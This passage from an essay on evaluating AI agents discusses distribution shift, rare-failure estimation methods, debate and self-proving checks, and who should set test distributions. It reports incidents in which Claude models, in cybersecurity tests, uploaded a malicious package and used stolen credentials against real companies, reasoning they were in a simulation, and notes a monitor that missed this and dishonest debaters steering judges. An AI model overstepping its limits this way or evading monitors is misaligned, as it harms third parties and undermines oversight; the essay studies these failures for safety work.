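Evan Hubinger instead treats errors caused by a difference between training and use as a separate problem. On this view, the objective may be fine, but the system learns something that fits it only on the training inputs. Demski defended a similar division, while agreeing that choosing the right probabilities is part of working out what we want. Developers often use a method, such as stopping training early, because it gives better results, without being able to say what quantity it maximises. Much of the result then depends on how the learner fills in whatever the developer left open.

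Wentworth's view is safer for writing a standard, because under it the writer must state the distribution along with the loss. Hubinger's distinction is more useful after a failure, when an investigator has to find out whether the developer rewarded the wrong thing or rewarded the right thing on unrepresentative inputs.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how hard that can be. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a target machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them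 to enter a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic says that its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. Suppose 999 in 1,000 training tasks are simulated, and a model sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If it assumes the training mix, it should still put the probability that it is in a simulation at about 91%. If half of the training tasks were real, the same evidence would reduce that probability to about 1%.

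But a wrong assumption about the mix can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic showed the same outputs, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and these copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. Clearer evidence in the transcript that the systems were real had little effect on what the model did until it was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns from the original transcript, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time, but it took none after Anthropic inserted a forceful note from the user prohibiting access.

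The testing distribution also had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The problem looks much more serious when the average includes only such cases. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found nothing else as severe, which gives a rate of about one run in 69 million. In simulated tests that Anthropic built with conditions similar to the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

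Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. Most of the 481 million transcripts didn't present the same temptation, while the simulated tests used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A standard for agents like these should therefore report the rate under dangerous conditions separately from an estimate of how often those conditions occur.

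### Separate errors that average out from errors that don't

Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. The developer can then keep training the system on recent inputs, and its performance over many decisions is what counts. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the agent files 200 of them a day in the wrong category until the developer retrains it a week later. At $2 each, the 1,400 corrections cost $2,800. Nobody had to predict the new layout, because the developer could see the errors and correct them before they added up to much.

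A payment of $50 million to a fraudster is different, because the money is gone before anyone can retrain the agent. In principle, an average can account for such a payment by giving it a large enough loss, but its probability is hard to estimate. As with the 500 black ravens in the earlier example, a failure with probability p on each input has a chance of about e^(−pn) of never appearing in n independent tests. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. After a million such tests, the limit is about 3 in a million, which allows an average of up to about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

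For the invoice agent, the upper limit on the expected loss is 3 in a million times $50 million, or $150 per invoice. If the agent saves $5 per invoice, a million clean tests can't show that it is worth using. The true failure rate may be far lower, but it would take 30 million clean tests to bring the limit down to $5.

Even that wouldn't be enough for a company that a single $50 million loss would bankrupt. The agent breaks even at one failure in ten million invoices, but at that rate the chance of at least one failure in a year is 63%, and savings on the other invoices can't make up for bankruptcy. To keep that chance to at most 1% a year, the company would need a failure rate of at most one in a billion, which would take three billion random tests to confirm.

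Errors also don't average out when they happen together. If 1,000 companies use the same agent, a fraudster who finds one invoice that fools it can send a copy to all of them on the same morning. The average number of failures per year might be the same as if they were spread out, but banks and insurers would find it much harder to absorb the losses.

Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, has pointed out that people assume the worst about an AI system for several reasons. These reasons can lead to different standards. If fraudsters will look for a weakness, or the system itself might, testers need to search for one as hard as they can. If the only worry is that the true failure rate is unknown, a safety margin on the estimate may be enough. The author of a standard should therefore say which reason applies.

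### Estimate the failures that random tests miss

A random sample will probably miss the cases that matter most. If one in a billion inputs is dangerous, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including one. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a related result about people and AI systems that try to agree on how good an outcome is, but may start with different beliefs about how likely each situation is. If they differ only about a very rare situation, a sampling method may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of possible situations.

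Nayebi concludes from this that rare high-loss situations get too little coverage, that "reward hacking" (scoring well without doing what people wanted) is inevitable somewhere in a large space, and that oversight should concentrate on the parts most relevant to safety. The theorem covers one family of sampling methods and uses a deliberately hard example, so it doesn't prove that any particular system will hack its reward. But a calculation shows that the advice to concentrate tests is sound.

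Suppose the invoice agent can lose $50 million only on invoices that request payment into a new bank account, and these are 0.01% of the total. A million random tests include about 100 of them. If the agent handles all 100 correctly, its failure rate on such invoices could still be as high as 3%. If the evaluator instead draws 10,000 tests from these invoices alone and sees no failure, the upper limit falls to 0.03%, or 3 in 100 million invoices overall. The limit is a hundred times lower even though the evaluator ran 99% fewer tests. Lowering it to one in a billion invoices overall would take 300,000 of these targeted tests, compared with three billion random ones.

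The saving depends on drawing the boundary correctly. If a fraudster can also succeed by altering the amount on an ordinary invoice, 300,000 tests on new bank accounts do not measure that risk. Before the incidents, Anthropic had a category for cybersecurity exercises but not for exercises with an open connection and no permitted solution. The best protection against such gaps is probably to interview people who have investigated past failures and to keep a share of the tests random.

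A model that passes a test may still have come close to failing it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, even if the answer they see is harmless. From these probabilities, they forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on a regularity in the highest probabilities. Write each one as 10^(−k). In many datasets, k shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this made-up example, the factor is two-thirds:

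| Number of queries | k | Probability for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They tried this on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of settings. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

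Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The method might forecast how often the invoice agent will mishandle honest suppliers' odd invoices next year, but it can't forecast what fraudsters will invent after studying the agent.

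Other methods estimate the probability of an event that may never appear in a sample. One of them, importance sampling, makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an evaluator generates suspicious invoices 1,000 times as often as they occur, each failure on one of them counts as a thousandth of a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small language models with precisely defined input distributions. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the models' internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

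Importance sampling requires the evaluator to know how likely each input is under the original distribution, which is possible for made-up distributions but not for real invoices. It also gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this happened often for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

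Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose a model scores each possible output, and an evaluator wants to know how often a forbidden output will score highest. The evaluator keeps the tenth of cases in which the forbidden output comes closest to the highest score, generates new cases like them, keeps the closest tenth again, and so on. Nine steps reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 cases per step, that takes about 9,000 cases instead of billions. Parulekar and Liu work with the model's internal activity instead of text, and they generate new cases from a fitted description of that activity, so the estimate can be wrong if the description is wrong.

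The best method in their experiments depended on the loss for a wrong estimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, an earlier standard loss is

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Under losses that penalize underestimates this heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better than the new one. Under losses that penalize overestimates and underestimates equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Parulekar and Liu also define a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable setting for how much worse an underestimate is. An evaluator who decides whether to release a system should probably prefer to overestimate, but one who has to send staff to investigate every alarm may not.

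The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will fail by calculating from the network's structure, without relying on samples of its behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the idea with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, all three hold with probability 10^(−18). An evaluator who knows that the catastrophe has this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples, while waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

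The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants estimates to come with an explanation of the network's structure, written for an algorithm to use and possibly too large for any person to understand.

So far the method works in simple cases. Suppose an artificial neuron passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input is standard Gaussian, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. We can calculate this without any samples, whereas an average over 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole networks. Its method starts from the input distribution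 and calculates approximate averages, variances and more complicated statistics for each layer in turn. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

Those networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs. A trained network has structure that the method can't yet capture in general, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of real invoices. A researcher at ARC suggests learning the input distribution from samples while still analysing the network by its structure, because training has shaped the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, whereas natural data hasn't been shaped that way. This is reasonable for weather data but less so for inputs that come from fraudsters or from a system that influences its own later inputs. An evaluator should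 treat those sources with the same suspicion as the network.

### Ask for a check on each answer

These estimates would be unnecessary for errors that a reliable check could catch every time. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum have proposed "self-proving" models, which must prove to a simple checking program that each answer is right. One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model that answers 53 for 212 and 159 can add that 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53 and 212 − 159 = 53. The first two equations show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both must also divide 53, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

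Only one of the guarantee's two parts depends on a distribution. How often the model produces an acceptable proof is an average over the inputs it receives, so a shift in those inputs can make it fail more often, or in the worst case every time. Even then, the checker rejects wrong answers on every input, apart from a small chance of error if it uses randomness. The versions of the 3-SAT proofs for the proof checker Lean have the same advantage, since a reader doesn't need to know how often the AI system that wrote them makes mistakes.

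The method requires an exact definition of a right answer. For an invoice, "the company owes this money" can't be defined exactly, but parts of the job can. A short program can refuse any large payment unless the agent attaches a purchase order that has a valid digital signature and lists the same amount and bank account. The mix of invoices then affects how often the agent finds the right document, but not which payments the program allows. A fraudster would have to steal a signing key or deceive the person who signs orders.

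Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to check answers that people can't check directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides who has won. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the halfway result. If they disagree about that, the error is in the first half, and otherwise it is in the second. After 20 questions they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If both systems argue optimally, a judge with little time can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

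This guarantee applies to each question, whatever the distribution. But it assumes that the judge decides the final step correctly, as Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of randomly chosen steps. A dishonest debater can steer the argument towards those steps, so the judge may err much more often in a debate. Debate therefore moves the input-distribution problem from the original questions to the steps that reach the judge, which a dishonest debater helps to choose.

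Automated judges have the same weakness. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which included claims about a simulation, and about 50% when it could not.

Debate also has trouble with long arguments that hide an error. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into 1,000 parts that all look plausible, and an honest opponent may know that one is wrong without being able to find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version in which one side splits up the claim and the other only gives probabilities for the parts. The honest side can then express general doubt, for example by rating each of 1,000 independent parts as 99.9% likely, which makes the whole claim only about 37% likely. Their guarantee applies only to arguments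 whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Nayebi adds that versions of debate with realistic limits on the AI systems' computing time still need a record of the work short enough for a person to check.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, outlines how a developer could use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument requires good human input, a solution to the problem of hidden errors, and a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Training must also continue during use, in a setting that can tolerate some errors. So even this sketch applies only where errors average out. It might cover an agent that files invoices, but the company would still need the signed order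 for the $50 million payment.

### Decide who sets and revises the distribution

The developer knows the most about the training data and can often see how people use the system. It can also change a test within days, whereas a regulator might need years. But the developer wants to release a product. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, rewarding it only for giving up, and another version without those tasks. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Its decision was understandable given the test results, but the tests didn't include the dangerous conditions.

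An outside evaluator has no product to release and can keep test inputs secret from the developer, but it needs access to do this well. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate the four incidents, see transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and receive confidential information from employees. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers also received employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, which raised questions about their independence. The agreement on the incidents initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access may hesitate to choose inputs that would embarrass it. Outsiders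 also make mistakes, and the same outside partner had built all four of the tests that went wrong.

A regulator can insist on access and require every company to use the same mix of inputs, which makes scores comparable. It can also represent people who are neither customers nor developers, such as the owners of the systems that installed the malicious package. But it usually knows less than companies do about how people use a system, and companies will train for any test that it publishes and leaves unchanged.

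It therefore seems best to divide the work. The developer can supply records of use, and an outside evaluator can draw test inputs from them and add cases they lack. A regulator, where there is one, can guarantee the evaluator's access and set the highest acceptable rate of failures that harm people other than the user. If a system can harm only its user, the user can set the acceptable rate instead.

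Whoever revises the distribution should follow rules written in advance, because a developer with a disappointing score can always find a reason to revise it. The break-even point between two systems can serve as a trigger. Reasoner F from the earlier example is the better choice while rare questions make up less than 5.4% of all questions. A company that chose F when the share was 3% could agree to repeat the comparison if a monthly sample of 2,000 questions contains more than 80 rare ones, or 4%. Serious incidents should also trigger a revision. After each revision, the evaluator can report scores under both the old and the new mix for a while, so that readers can tell whether the system or the test has changed.

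### A checklist

The entries on the right are examples for the invoice agent.

| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs that the main score describes | A random sample of this month's real invoices |
| The inputs that an opponent might send | Invoices from fraud experts who have studied the agent |
| The errors that may average out, and their loss | Wrong categories, at $2 each |
| The limit for errors that may not | One large fraudulent payment per billion invoices |
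| The rare cases that need their own tests | Requests to pay into a new bank account |
| What the estimates assume | Honest suppliers behave as they did last year |
| The answers that need an individual check | Any payment over $100,000 needs a signed order |
| What happens when a check fails | The agent stops, and an employee decides within a day |
| Who draws the test inputs, and who can see them | An outside auditor, who shows them to the developer only after scoring |
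| What triggers a revision | A new type of fraud, or twice as many requests to change accounts |
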